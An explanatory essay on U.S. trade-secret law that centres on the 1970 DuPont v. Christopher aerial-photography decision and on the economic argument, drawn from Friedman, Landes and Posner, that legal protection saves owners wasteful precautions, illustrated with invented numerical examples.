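# DuPont v. Christopher and the argument that trade-secret law averts wasteful precautions

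## Trade secrets and the cost of guarding them

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Formulas, chemical processes, designs and computer programs can all qualify. So can the knowledge that a certain process does not work, since a competitor would pay to avoid spending years finding that out. A patent gives an inventor a monopoly for a fixed number of years in return for publishing the invention. A trade secret requires no application or government approval, but it lasts only as long as it stays secret, so its holder has to guard it.

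Guarding trade secrets is expensive, and some of that spending may be wasteful for society. Law and economics scholars make this argument using *DuPont v. Christopher*, the 1970 decision in which a United States appeals court held that photographing a half-built chemical plant from an airplane was an improper way to learn its owner's secrets. If courts will hold the photographer liable, the owner can leave the construction site without a roof and spend the money on something else. It is harder to say whether the same reasoning applies to AI companies' secrets, which depends on what the law protects and how much harm theft does.

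### What an owner must prove

American courts have recognised claims for stolen trade secrets since 1837, twenty years after the first English case. State and federal statutes now cover most of the field. Nearly all the states have adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that a national conference of state commissioners approved in 1979 and amended in 1985. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave owners a right to sue in federal court. The state and federal definitions of a trade secret are similar, and in places identical.

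Mark Lemley writes in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (2008) that an owner must prove that the information is valuable and secret, that the owner took reasonable precautions to protect it, and that the defendant wrongfully acquired, used or disclosed it.

The first element is broad. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information", however stored, so long as the information is valuable because others who could profit from it do not know it. A way of casting metal that every foundry knows is therefore not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the trade has heard of it. But two firms that independently discover the same process can each have a trade secret in it, provided the rest of the industry does not know it.

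The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The drafters of the Uniform Act mention telling employees that the secret exists, limiting access to those who need to know, and controlling entry to the plant. An owner who displays the information in public or prints it in a trade journal can lose protection. What else courts require depends on the circumstances, but they do not insist on extreme or unduly expensive procedures. Courts also disagree about why the requirement exists. Lemley describes two explanations: precautions show that the secret was worth a lawsuit, or they make it more likely that a rival who has the information obtained it wrongfully. The requirement limits the economic argument, because owners must still take some precautions to receive legal protection.

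Misappropriation, the third element, means acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret in a way the law forbids. "Improper means" of learning a secret include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breaching a duty of secrecy or persuading someone else to breach one. A company that buys information when it knows, or has reason to know, that someone stole it also commits misappropriation. So does an employee who leaves with a secret and discloses it in breach of a duty of confidence, which courts will generally imply even when the employment contract doesn't mention one. The conduct need not break any other law. The commentary to the Uniform Act cites the flight over DuPont's plant as an example of otherwise lawful behaviour that was improper in the circumstances.

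### What stays lawful

A rival who works out the secret independently owes the owner nothing, whereas a patent binds even an independent inventor. The rival may also reverse engineer the product, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. *Reverse Engineering* (2017), from the American Bar Association's handbook on the Economic Espionage Act, reports that every state's trade-secret law permits this. The U.S. Code expressly excludes both reverse engineering and independent derivation from improper means. California's version of the Uniform Act, as published by FindLaw, does too, but specifies that reverse engineering "alone" is not improper. That qualification matters because the rival must have obtained the product honestly, for instance by buying it on the open market, so reverse engineering is no defense for someone who steals a prototype and takes it apart.

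The drafters' list of proper means also includes learning a secret under a licence from its owner, from published literature, or by looking at something on public display.

These exceptions can remove the protection entirely. In one case that the drafters cite, a company had sold and leased a camera without restrictions, and a rival could have reverse engineered it in several days; the court refused relief. If reverse engineering is long and expensive, however, the person who completes it may hold the result as a new trade secret. Legal protection is therefore most useful for information that a finished product does not reveal, such as the layout of the factory that made it. A right to sue also replaces only some precautions, because a firm that fears lawful imitation still has a reason to spend money making its products hard to take apart.

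### What a court can do afterwards

Plaintiffs usually first ask for an injunction, an order that forbids the defendant to use or disclose the secret. Under the Uniform Act, it should last only long enough to cancel the defendant's head start. The drafters give the example of an industry with three firms. B steals A's secret, and a court bars B from using it. C later discovers the same secret by lawful reverse engineering. The order against B should end once B's lead is gone, since everyone who could profit from the information now has it and restraining B any longer would only reduce competition. Courts can also withhold an injunction in the public interest. In 1967 a New York court declined to stop a misappropriator from supplying the government with an aircraft weapons control system, because the order would have endangered military personnel in Vietnam.

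Damages cover the owner's actual loss, plus any gain to the misappropriator not already counted in that loss. The alternative is a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may add as much as twice the award; *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings* sets the same ceiling for federal cases. Damages do not cover harm to anyone else, which will matter later for secrets that could be dangerous if misused.

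The federal chapter on trade secrets, also in WIPO's collection, lets a judge in extraordinary circumstances order officers to seize property without warning the other party, to stop a secret from spreading. The owner must show, among other things, that the other party has both the secret and the property to be seized, and would evade an ordinary order. If the officers take a storage device, the court must keep it off any network until the hearing unless both parties consent.

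Prosecution under the Economic Espionage Act is the most severe remedy. An individual who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. An organisation can be fined up to $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. Ordinary commercial theft carries up to ten years in prison. Courts count the research costs that the thief avoided as part of the secret's value.

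None of these remedies can make people forget a secret. Once it is generally known, it is no longer a trade secret, and the owner is left with a claim for money against whoever disclosed it. To save owners the cost of precautions such as fences, the law therefore has to work mainly by deterring theft.

### What theft uses up

Suppose a burglar steals $1,000 worth of silver from a house. The household is $1,000 poorer and the burglar $1,000 richer, so it may seem that society as a whole has lost nothing. But the burglar spent $300 worth of time and tools on the job, and the household had already paid $200 for a lock that failed. The household is down $1,200, the burglar is up $700, and the two of them together are $500 worse off. The $1,200 is the private loss. The $500, the part that nobody recovers, is the social loss. (The figures are invented.)

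Richard Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, used theft in this way as an analogy for monopoly, building on earlier work by the economists Gordon Tullock and Gary Becker. The chance of a transfer draws resources into theft and then into protection against it, and society loses whatever those resources would otherwise have produced. David Friedman, in *Crime*, adds a reason to think the loss is large. If burglary pays better than washing dishes, dishwashers will become burglars until the easy targets are gone and the last recruit does no better than before. For that last burglar, the effort and risk fully offset the value of the silver. In the example above, the $300 would rise to $1,000, the burglar's net gain would vanish, and the social loss would equal the household's entire $1,200. Thieves with a particular talent would still gain, which reduces the social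 loss somewhat.

Some locks may still be worth their cost. Steven Shavell's *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (1991) compares what victims choose to spend on precautions with what would be best for everyone, in a model with no public enforcement of law. Each household spends *x* on precautions. A thief gets in with probability *p* and takes *s(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The household chooses *x* to minimise *p·s(x) + x*, its expected losses plus the cost of its precautions.

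Precautions can help in three ways. A hidden safe reduces what the thief takes once inside. Iron bars on the windows do this as well, but the thief can see them from the street and may go next door instead, which helps the household at its neighbour's expense. And if every household buys safes or bars, burglary pays less and there is less of it. Shavell calls these the theft reduction, diversion and deterrence effects. They lead to different stopping points, depending on who is choosing:

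- A household with hidden precautions treats *p* as fixed and spends until *−p·s′(x) = 1*, where the last dollar of precautions saves a dollar of silver.
- All the households acting together also count deterrence, and stop where *−p′(x)·s(x) − p(x)·s′(x) = 1*.
- Society as a whole wants to minimise precautions plus thieves' effort. Silver that merely changes hands drops out of the sum, which leaves deterrence alone: *−p′(x)·s(x) = 1*.

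The last condition values deterrence by the silver that thieves would have taken, even though taking it is not a social cost. This works because, as with Friedman's marginal burglar, thieves keep stealing until the effort of one more theft equals the loot, so preventing a $1,000 theft saves about $1,000 worth of effort. In Shavell's example, a precaution makes such a theft 10 per cent less likely and is therefore worth $100 both to the victims and to society.

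Victims who act as a group will thus spend too much, because they pay to keep their silver when it makes no difference to society who holds it. A household acting alone may spend too much or too little, because it ignores the deterrence it provides for others but gains from saving its own silver and from sending burglars next door. An essay from the Independent Institute, an American research organisation, objects to counting locks as waste, because it is cheaper for prudent people to lock their own doors than for the police to watch every house around the clock. The point is fair, since enforcement uses up resources too, and Friedman warns that spending a hundred dollars to prevent a ten-dollar theft is worse than the theft. Law saves money only where the precautions and theft it prevents would cost more than the courts, lawyers and police it requires.

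Unlike the owner of stolen silver, the owner of a stolen formula still has it and loses only the advantage of being the only one who does. If the theft costs the owner $6 million in profits, while a rival earns $2 million more and customers pay $4 million less, the gains offset the loss. If the spying cost $500,000 and the owner's guards $1 million, the private loss is $7 million but the social loss is only $1.5 million, plus whatever society loses if the owner now does less research. That last loss is hard to measure, and much of the disagreement over trade-secret law is about its size. When the thief uses the secret to injure people who never owned it, the social loss can exceed the private one, and an owner who considers only its own losses will guard the secret too little.

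AI companies' secrets are unusually portable. A model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work, are stored as computer files. A copy works as well as the original, so anyone who has one can run the model without paying for the training. The developer may not notice the copying because it still has its own file.

A fence keeps out anyone who cannot get over it, including people no court could summon, but its owner pays for it whether or not a thief comes. A right to sue costs little until someone uses it, and may save the owner the price of a fence if the threat of a suit deters thieves. The right is worth much less against a thief whom the owner cannot identify or a court cannot reach.

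## The 1970 decision in DuPont v. Christopher

On 19 March 1969, employees at DuPont's plant in Beaumont, Texas, noticed an airplane circling over a part of the site still under construction. The company investigated at once and learned by that afternoon that two local photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, had taken sixteen pictures of the new building from the plane. DuPont contacted them the same day and asked who had hired them, but they would not say because the client wanted to remain anonymous.

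The Christophers later developed the pictures and delivered them to their client. Judge Goldberg's opinion for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, *E.I. duPont deNemours Co. v. Christopher* (1970), recounts these events but does not date the delivery, so DuPont may have found the photographers before their client had seen any of the pictures.

The new plant was going to make methanol, an alcohol used as a chemical raw material, by a process that DuPont had developed but not patented. DuPont said that the research had been long and expensive, that the process gave it an advantage over other methanol producers, and that it had taken special precautions to keep the process secret. The finished building would hide much of the equipment, but during construction parts of it were visible from directly overhead. DuPont claimed that a skilled person could deduce the process from photographs.

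DuPont could not find out who the client was, so it sued the photographers. It sought damages for the loss it said it had already suffered, and orders forbidding the Christophers to circulate the pictures or take any more.

### A ruling without a trial

The Christophers asked the trial court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that even if everything DuPont alleged was true, the law gave DuPont no remedy for it. In depositions they again refused to name the client. On 5 June 1969, eleven weeks after the flight, the court ruled against them on every motion and ordered them to reveal the name. But it also allowed them an immediate (interlocutory) appeal on one question, whether DuPont had stated a valid claim.

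The appeals court held on 20 July 1970 that DuPont had stated a valid legal claim. Five weeks later the three judges refused to rehear the case, and none of their colleagues asked for a vote on a rehearing by the full court.

When a court decides whether a plaintiff has stated a claim, it takes the plaintiff's allegations as true. Nobody had yet proved that the methanol process was secret, that the photographs revealed it, or that any competitor had used them. Yet Goldberg wrote in places as though the facts had been proved, as when he described DuPont as making reasonable efforts to preserve secrecy. Ronald Winfrey (1970), in *Aerial Photography Is an Improper Means of Acquiring a Trade Secret*, a case note in the *St. Mary's Law Journal*, pointed out that the court never specified what those efforts were. He guessed that DuPont had put up fences or something similar, since the process was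 visible only from the air. He also wrote that whether precautions are reasonable is a question of fact. Such questions are ordinarily decided at trial, and no trial had taken place.

Goldberg wrote that putting a roof over the unfinished plant would have been an "enormous expense", but he gave no figure and cited no evidence of the cost. He also did not discuss cheaper precautions. DuPont might have hung canvas over the most revealing equipment, or installed that equipment last. A trial could have examined whether such measures would have worked. If canvas would have been enough, DuPont's claim to have taken reasonable precautions would look much weaker, however expensive the roof.

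The case also does not show that legal protection led DuPont to spend less on precautions. The company left the site uncovered before any court had ruled on aerial photography under Texas law. It may have counted on the courts to protect it, decided that a roof was too expensive even without legal protection, or not considered the risk of aerial photography.

The case was in federal court because the parties were citizens of different states, and in such cases federal judges apply state law. No Texas court had faced these facts, so the Fifth Circuit had to predict how one would rule. Its prediction did not bind the Texas courts.

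### Why flying legally was no defence

The Christophers pointed out that they had stayed in public airspace, violated no aviation standard, deceived nobody and owed DuPont no duty of confidence. They argued that taking a trade secret was wrongful only if the taker trespassed, did something else illegal or betrayed a confidence. Goldberg conceded that every earlier case had involved at least one of these, but he did not think Texas law required any of them.

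His main authority was *Hyde Corporation v. Huffines*, a 1958 decision of the Texas Supreme Court. That court had adopted a rule from section 757 of the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. Under the rule, someone who discloses or uses another's trade secret without a privilege to do so is liable if either

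(a) he discovered the secret by improper means, or

(b) his disclosure or use breaches a confidence that the owner placed in him.

Because breach of confidence has a clause to itself, "improper means" has to include something else.

The Christophers relied on a later Texas decision, *Furr's v. United Specialty Advertising* (1960), in which the court wrote that a plaintiff must show that the defendant obtained the secret through a breach of confidence. Goldberg thought this applied only to cases like *Furr's*. The plaintiff there had fully explained its advertising scheme to the defendant while trying to sell it, and the public already knew about the scheme, so there was no secret left to protect. Nobody suggested that the defendant had learned of the scheme improperly, so the only wrong it could have committed was to break a confidence afterwards. Goldberg added that if breach of confidence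 covered every kind of commercial misconduct, clause (a) would be "either surplusage or persiflage".

This answers *Furr's* well, but it does not quite defeat the Christophers. They could accept that clause (a) covers more than breach of confidence and still say that it covers only theft, trespass, fraud and other illegal acts. To rule that out, Goldberg needed the Restatement drafters' commentary on the section, in which they wrote that means can be improper even if they harm only the owner's interest in the secret. Their examples were fraudulent misrepresentation, wiretapping, eavesdropping "or other espionage". They thought a complete list impossible, so they described improper means generally as those that fall below "the generally accepted standards of commercial morality and reasonable conduct".

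Goldberg found some support in two other Texas decisions from 1958. In one, the Texas Supreme Court had quoted with approval the view that the proper way to obtain a competitor's process is to inspect and analyse the product. In the other, *Brown v. Fowler*, a lower court had said that even a simple discovery keeps its value against a competitor who learns it unfairly, without spending what the discoverer spent.

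The Fifth Circuit's prediction of Texas law seems reasonable, though a Texas court could have gone the other way. The precedents contained a broad phrase that nobody had applied to strangers who broke no law and only looked. Once the Fifth Circuit decided that the phrase covered them, the legality of the flight no longer mattered, and the judges did not consider whether the Christophers' route had complied with federal aviation rules.

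### Morality, cost and available defences

Goldberg gave three reasons for calling the flight improper. He ran them together, but they can lead to different results in other cases.

Goldberg based the decision partly on commercial morality. In *Hyde*, the Texas Supreme Court had said that the law tended to enforce higher standards of conduct in business, and Goldberg thought the flight fell short of them. He compared it to piracy. He wrote that a company should not have to take unreasonable precautions to stop someone from doing what he ought not to do in the first place.

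He was also concerned about the cost of protection. Courts must stop tolerating espionage, he wrote, when guarding against it costs so much that "the spirit of inventiveness is dampened". Economists later took up this part of the opinion, but Goldberg's point was narrower than a complaint about waste. Suppose that a roof would have cost DuPont $1 million and that the process was worth $50 million to the company. DuPont would still have developed the process, so its inventiveness would have survived the expense. It would also have spent $1 million to keep out a camera. Goldberg's sentence gives a court no reason to care about that money unless spending it discourages invention, whereas someone who objects to waste would count it anyway. (These figures are invented too.)

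The remaining reason was that DuPont had no reasonable way to defend itself. Goldberg phrased the rule as a commandment against taking a secret "through deviousness" when "countervailing defenses are not reasonably available". He wrote that an owner need not guard against unanticipated, undetectable or unpreventable methods of espionage.

The words "unanticipated" and "undetectable" fit the flight badly. DuPont detected it within hours, and Goldberg called industrial espionage "a popular sport" in parts of industry and dismissed the flight as "a school boy's trick", which suggests that a careful company could have anticipated it. DuPont could also have prevented the photographs from revealing anything by putting a roof over the site, so "unpreventable" must mean something like "unpreventable at a reasonable price". The argument about available defences therefore depends on the cost of the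 roof, which nobody had proved.

Moral standards probably could not have decided the case without the argument about cost. The Restatement refers to *generally accepted* standards, and Goldberg cited no evidence of what chemical companies accepted. If espionage was a popular sport, some of them accepted it. He seems to have been describing how businesses ought to behave, and reasonable people could have disagreed with him about this flight. Taking photographs from a public place is usually innocent. The most suspicious fact is that the client stayed anonymous and the photographers kept its identity secret even after DuPont complained. But honest buyers sometimes want anonymity too, for instance when they are assembling land and do not want its owners to raise their prices.

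It also isn't enough to say that the client was trying to avoid the expense of research, since lawful reverse engineering can avoid much of that expense too.

Goldberg's own rule is the clearest evidence that morality alone was not enough to decide the case. Suppose DuPont had finished the plant but left it open to the sky for ten years, although an ordinary roof would have hidden the process, and the Christophers had then made the same flight for the same client and with the same motives. Under the rule, DuPont would probably lose because it had failed to take reasonable precautions. The only difference would be that DuPont could easily have protected the process, since the flight would be no more honourable.

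The cost of precautions is not enough for a claim either. If a rival company's chemical engineer had happened to look down from a scheduled flight and seen the unfinished plant, covering it would have cost DuPont just as much. But the engineer would not have been devious, and Goldberg's commandment applies only to people who have been. The best reading of the decision is that DuPont had a claim both because the Christophers were deliberately spying and because stopping them would have been unreasonably expensive.

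In *The Role of "Commercial Morality" in Trade Secret Doctrine*, Lynda Oswald (2020) finds that courts invoke commercial morality without defining it or explaining how it applies, which is a problem when the phrase replaces careful analysis. She would still keep the concept because it lets judges focus on the defendant's conduct rather than the nature of the alleged secret, and be fair to both parties. She would like courts to acknowledge openly that they use it for this purpose.

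Oswald traces the phrase in American case law to 1852 and counts twenty-one trade-secret cases that used it in the seventeen years before *Christopher*. By her count, about sixty published court opinions had cited *Christopher* by 2020, mostly on the meaning of improper means. Goldberg's remarks on commercial morality had been cited only thirteen times.

### Fences, roofs and lawful observation

The decision did not excuse DuPont from guarding its plant. Goldberg wrote that owners might have to build "ordinary fences and roofs" to keep people from looking in. Courts could require reasonable precautions, but not "an impenetrable fortress". DuPont's unfinished plant had no roof, but a finished chemical plant normally has one or some other cover, which its owner pays for mainly to keep the weather out. DuPont did not have to buy an additional cover for the building site, and that cover would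 have been useless once the builders had finished.

Goldberg also wanted to leave competitors some freedom to observe one another. Besides independent research and reverse engineering, he allowed a company to compare a rival's prices and examine its products for quality, components and methods of manufacture. He added that the law does not protect everything outside plain view or forbid all information obtained with an optical aid. Binoculars or a long lens may therefore be acceptable in some circumstances, though he did not say which. He wrote that the meaning of "improper" would always depend on time, place and circumstances, and he declined to list improper methods.

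A competitor who wants to photograph a rival's loading dock from the road cannot tell from the opinion whether this is healthy competition or espionage. If the competitor doesn't take the photograph, to be safe, the law has discouraged some of the observation that Goldberg hoped to preserve. He did not try to weigh this loss against the price of a roof.

In one sentence that goes much further than the rest of the opinion, Goldberg wrote that it is improper to learn a process without spending the time and money to discover it independently, unless the owner voluntarily discloses it or fails to take reasonable precautions. Taken literally, this would make the engineer on the scheduled flight liable as soon as his employer used what he had seen, and it would turn almost any lucky discovery into misappropriation. It also fits poorly with Goldberg's insistence that industrialists need room to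 observe each other, and with his later requirement of deviousness. The narrower rule is more plausible, although Winfrey gave prominence to the broad one by stating in his full title that trade secrets may be properly discovered "only" by reverse engineering, independent research or the owner's voluntary disclosure.

The judges held only that aerial photography, from whatever altitude, was an improper method of discovering the secrets exposed while DuPont was building this plant. That holding would extend easily to a drone sent over a rival's building site, but satellite images are a harder case. Oswald mentions Google Earth as one variation the facts invite. A company that looks at a mapping service's public images has not sent anyone to spy, yet it may learn just as much, and the owner would have to buy the same roof to prevent it.

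### What became of the case

The Fifth Circuit sent the case back for a trial on the facts, but the trial never took place. DuPont and the Christophers, father and son, jointly asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Oswald's *The 50th Anniversary of E.I. DuPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher*. The client's identity had still not been revealed. Quimbee's *E.I. DuPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* also lists a 1971 Supreme Court citation, 400 U.S. 1024, beside the Fifth Circuit's.

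DuPont therefore won the legal argument but got no judgment against the party most likely to use its process. Goldberg had written that DuPont had a valid claim to stop the client from using the photographs, but a court cannot enforce an order against an unidentified party. DuPont could sue the photographers only because someone had noticed their plane, and it had moved unusually quickly. It traced the photographers on the day of the flight, sued them, and persuaded the trial court to order them to name their client.

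The judges also assumed facts that were never tested. No court decided whether a skilled person could have deduced the process from sixteen photographs, what precautions DuPont had taken on the ground, or how much a roof would have cost. The opinion is good authority for what the Fifth Circuit thought the law was, but weak evidence that legal protection costs less than a roof.

In December 1970, Winfrey welcomed the decision's adoption of the Restatement's approach as "a step in the right direction". He thought it protected both inventors and their competitors, because courts would prevent unscrupulous espionage while rivals could still use what an owner had not taken reasonable precautions to hide. He did not ask whether a roof would cost as much as Goldberg supposed.

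His note is more useful on the law's earlier development. In 1917 the Supreme Court decided another DuPont case, *E. I. du Pont de Nemours Powder Co. v. Masland*. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that calling a trade secret property explained very little. He relied instead on the fact that the defendant had learned the secret through a confidence he had accepted, and that the law required some basic good faith of him. Winfrey treated *Christopher* as a continuation of this idea. But Holmes's reasoning does not obviously apply to the Christophers, who had accepted no confidence from DuPont. A court can hold them liable only if it believes that people owe some good faith even to companies they have never dealt with, and Goldberg needed the Restatement to support that principle.

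A second precedent in the note, *Smith v. Dravo Corporation* (1953), is more helpful to DuPont. In that case, another federal appeals court said that the question was how the defendant did learn the secret, not how he could have learned it. The Texas Supreme Court approved this test in 1958. The test answers the argument that a process any passing pilot could see was hardly a secret. It does not help the Christophers that someone else might have seen the plant innocently, because they did not see it that way themselves.

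Winfrey also cited an anonymous 1923 *Columbia Law Review* note that described trade-secret law as a conflict between the policies of leaving individuals free to support themselves and encouraging business enterprise. Winfrey took the note to mean that companies would stop developing their own new products and processes if competitors could use any method to discover them. Goldberg's worry about inventiveness was thus almost fifty years old, but he added that even failed spying can discourage an inventor who has to spend too much to prevent it.

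Oswald counts more than 250 citations of the case by law review commentators, who call it "canonical" and "celebrated", but only about sixty by courts. Oswald also reports that by the decision's fiftieth anniversary, no other published opinion had held a defendant liable for misappropriation that was neither illegal nor a breach of contract or confidence. The decision may have deterred such spying, owners may seldom notice the spying, or most spies may also break some other law. The number of published opinions is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

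## The economic argument of Friedman, Landes and Posner

Four years after the Fifth Circuit's decision, the U.S. Supreme Court described in more detail what companies would do if the law did not protect their secrets. *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974) concerned synthetic crystals used to detect radiation. A division of Kewanee began research on them in 1949 and by 1966, after spending more than $1 million, could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody else had done. Some of its employees later left to form or join Bicron, which grew a crystal of the same size within about eight months of its founding. Kewanee sued under Ohio's trade-secret law. The Supreme Court held that federal patent law left Ohio free to have such a law.

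Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion relied partly on what owners would spend to protect their secrets if the law did not. Without a remedy against disloyal employees, he wrote, companies would turn to more "self-help". They would tighten security, divide the knowledge among many employees, and pay the few who had to know the whole secret enough to keep them loyal. Small companies would find this hardest to afford, and an inventor with little money would work only with people he already trusted. Owners would also hesitate to license a secret process to a manufacturer who had no legal duty to protect it, so they might build a new factory when an existing one would have sufficed. Burger also mentioned the cost of guarding against burglary, wiretapping and bribery, and cited *Christopher* when he listed aerial reconnaissance among the possible improper means.

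Burger was predicting these costs and gave no figures for them. His source for the passage on loyalty was a law-journal article. His list is still more useful than Goldberg's example of the roof, because it includes costs that don't appear in a security budget. A company that divides a job among four people so that none of them understands all of it may never count the lost efficiency as a cost of precaution.

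Edmund Kitch, in *The Law and Economics of Rights in Valuable Information* (1980), then read *Christopher* as a decision aimed at preventing wasteful spending, though Goldberg had objected to the expense of precautions only where it discouraged invention.

### Forbidding the most expensive methods

Kitch had little company. Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991), in *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, called the subject "a neglected orphan in economic analysis" and named him as an exception. All three taught at the University of Chicago Law School, and Posner was also a federal appeals judge. (An authorised Spanish translation appeared as *Algunos Principios Económicos sobre el Derecho del Secreto comercial*.)

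Friedman, Landes and Posner wanted to explain why the law protects a trade secret so much less than it protects other property. Someone who loses a watch still owns it, but someone who lets a trade secret slip has no claim to it, and can usually sue a rival only for some other wrong, such as trespass or breach of contract. They therefore wrote that there is "in a sense no law of trade secrets" (quoted in Chally 2004, *The Law of Trade Secrets*).

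Friedman and colleagues treated *Christopher* as an exception. A burglar would be liable for trespass even if no law of trade secrets existed, but the court had found no trespass by the Christophers, so their flight could have violated only a right in the secret itself. This makes the case a good test of what trade-secret law adds.

Friedman, Landes and Posner start from the fact that companies use information to produce information. Each company would like to keep its own secrets and learn everyone else's. If companies had to agree on a rule before knowing who would discover what, they would want some protection for their own secrets and some access to others'. Friedman, Landes and Posner argue that the law provides both by forbidding only the most expensive ways of uncovering a secret, which are expensive mainly because they lead companies to spend money on defences.

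Friedman, Landes and Posner's main example is a promise by employees not to reveal what they learn at work. If courts refused to enforce such promises, an employer might split each task among more people so that each knew less. Or he might hire relatives, who may be less competent but are more likely to be loyal, and whom the family can punish informally if they are not. Both responses make the business less efficient and cost more than enforcing the promise.

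Reverse engineering is different because forbidding it would achieve less at greater cost. A manufacturer who studies a rival's product learns things he can use in designing his own, so society recovers part of what the first company loses. Allowing reverse engineering also saves the expense of lawsuits.

Friedman and colleagues compare these rules to espionage between states. International law, as they describe it, tolerates studying another country's newspapers and statistics, photographing it from satellites and posting military attachés to its capital, but not bribery, blackmail, kidnapping or theft. They attribute the difference partly to how costly the tolerated methods are to prevent, and partly to reciprocity, since each country accepts foreign attachés so that it can send its own. The comparison does not fit *Christopher* well, because states may photograph one another from above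 but companies may not, even though putting a roof over a site would cost a state no less. A likely reason is that a court can make a photographer in Beaumont pay damages, while a country can do little about a foreign satellite.

Friedman, Landes and Posner also give three reasons an inventor might choose secrecy over a patent. First, applying for a patent is expensive even if the invention is worth little, while the cost of guarding a secret rises roughly with its value to potential thieves, so secrecy may be cheaper for a modest invention. Second, the inventor may expect rivals to need longer than the life of a patent to make the same discovery. Third, he may have something valuable that the patent office will not accept. In the last two cases, he profits from secrecy only until someone else makes the discovery, so a long period of profit is some evidence that the invention deserved more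 than patent law offered. Society loses the disclosure that a patent would have required, but Friedman and colleagues doubt that this loss is very large.

The explanation based on defensive spending has an advantage over the more familiar one, that the law protects secrets to reward invention. *The Economic Structure of Trade Secret Law* (Chiang, 2025) points out that rewarding invention does not easily explain why a defendant must have behaved improperly. Nor does it explain why the owner must take measures to preserve secrecy after the invention exists. Friedman and colleagues can explain the first requirement, because improper methods are the ones that provoke costly defences. They have less to offer on the second, which Posner faced as a judge in *Rockwell v Dev I*.

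### Two kinds of precaution

In the paper's model, a single company has a secret worth *L*, which it can lose in two ways. Theft, which here includes any conduct that the law forbids, happens with probability *p*. Accidental disclosure or reverse engineering happens with probability *q*. The company spends *x* on preventing theft and *y* on preventing the other losses, so *p* falls as *x* rises and *q* falls as *y* rises. The cost of a fence is part of *x*, and the cost of sealing a machine's components in resin so that a buyer cannot examine them is part of *y*.

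The company wants to minimise the sum of its expected losses and its precautions, which the paper calls L\*:

L\* = [p(x)(1 − q(y)) + q(y)(1 − p(x)) + q(y)p(x)]L + x + y

The terms in the square brackets are the chances of losing the secret by theft alone, by the other route alone, and by both. The loss is *L* in each case because a company can lose a secret only once. The terms sum to *p + q − pq*.

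Suppose the company spends one more dollar on *x*. The chance of theft changes by *p′(x)*, which is negative, and the chance of losing the secret at all changes by *p′(x)(1 − q)*. The factor (1 − q) is there because preventing a theft is useful only if the secret would not have got out anyway. The company keeps spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. The same reasoning applies to *y*, which gives two conditions:

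- p′(x)(1 − q)L + 1 = 0
- q′(y)(1 − p)L + 1 = 0

A company will therefore spend more on a valuable secret than on a trivial one, and more on precautions that work well. The conditions also imply that a precaution against one kind of loss is worth less when the secret is likely to be lost the other way. Fences are a poor investment if a rival can easily reverse engineer the product (high *q*), and there is little point in resin if thieves are likely to get the secret (high *p*).

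American law forbids theft but allows reverse engineering. Friedman and colleagues give two reasons why this should keep *x* low. First, compared with having no legal protection, the threat of a lawsuit deters some thieves, so the company has fewer thefts left to prevent and each additional dollar of precautions prevents less. Second, *q* is higher than it would be if the law also banned reverse engineering, and a company that may lose its secret anyway has less reason to pay for guards.

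Spending on *y* should be high, again for two reasons. The law offers no substitute for it, as the broader law would. And if theft becomes rarer, a secret that survives reverse engineering is more likely to survive altogether, so protecting it from reverse engineering is worth more. Suppose a $10 million secret has a 20 per cent chance of leaking through reverse engineering, and a $700,000 redesign of the product would cut that to 10 per cent. If the chance of theft is 50 per cent, the redesign saves the company only $500,000 in expected losses, because half the time a thief will have taken the secret regardless. If the law reduces the chance of theft to 10 per cent, the redesign saves $900,000 and the company will pay for it. (These figures are invented, like the others in this section.)

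The law reduces *x* only if it reduces the amount of theft that an extra dollar of precautions prevents. Making theft less likely is not enough. If the law deterred four fifths of thieves whatever the company did, it would meet this condition, because a fence would then stop only a fifth as many thefts as before. But if the law lowered the chance of theft by the same five percentage points with or without the fence, the fence would prevent as much theft as before. The company would be better off but would spend just as much on fences.

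### The roof

A roof is a simpler case than the general model because the company either builds it or does not. Suppose that DuPont's process is worth $10 million, that a roof over the construction site costs $2 million, and that reverse engineering is impossible, so *q* is zero. If photographing the site is lawful, a rival has a 50 per cent chance of learning the process without a roof and a 5 per cent chance with one. If photographing it is unlawful, most rivals will not try, and the chance without a roof is only 10 per cent. With a roof it is still 5 per cent, because some spies will bribe a workman instead.

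| | Chance of theft | Expected loss | Cost of roof | Total cost to owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal protection, no roof | 50% | $5 million | none | $5 million |
| No legal protection, roof | 5% | $0.5 million | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Legal protection, no roof | 10% | $1 million | none | $1 million |
| Legal protection, roof | 5% | $0.5 million | $2 million | $2.5 million |

Without legal protection, the $2 million roof saves $4.5 million in expected losses, so DuPont builds it. With protection, the roof saves only $500,000, so DuPont leaves the site open. The law reduces the company's total cost from $2.5 million to $1 million.

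Theft is more common in the second case because DuPont would have built a roof without the law but does not build one with it. The chance of losing the process therefore rises from 5 to 10 per cent. DuPont is still better off with legal protection, because the additional risk costs less than the roof it no longer needs.

This also complicates the claim that legal protection raises *y*. The argument was that outlawing theft makes it rarer, which makes other precautions more worthwhile. Theft does become rarer if the company's precautions stay the same. But if the company responds by leaving off the roof, theft may become more common, and the $700,000 redesign would then be worth slightly less than before ($900,000 instead of $950,000). Friedman and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

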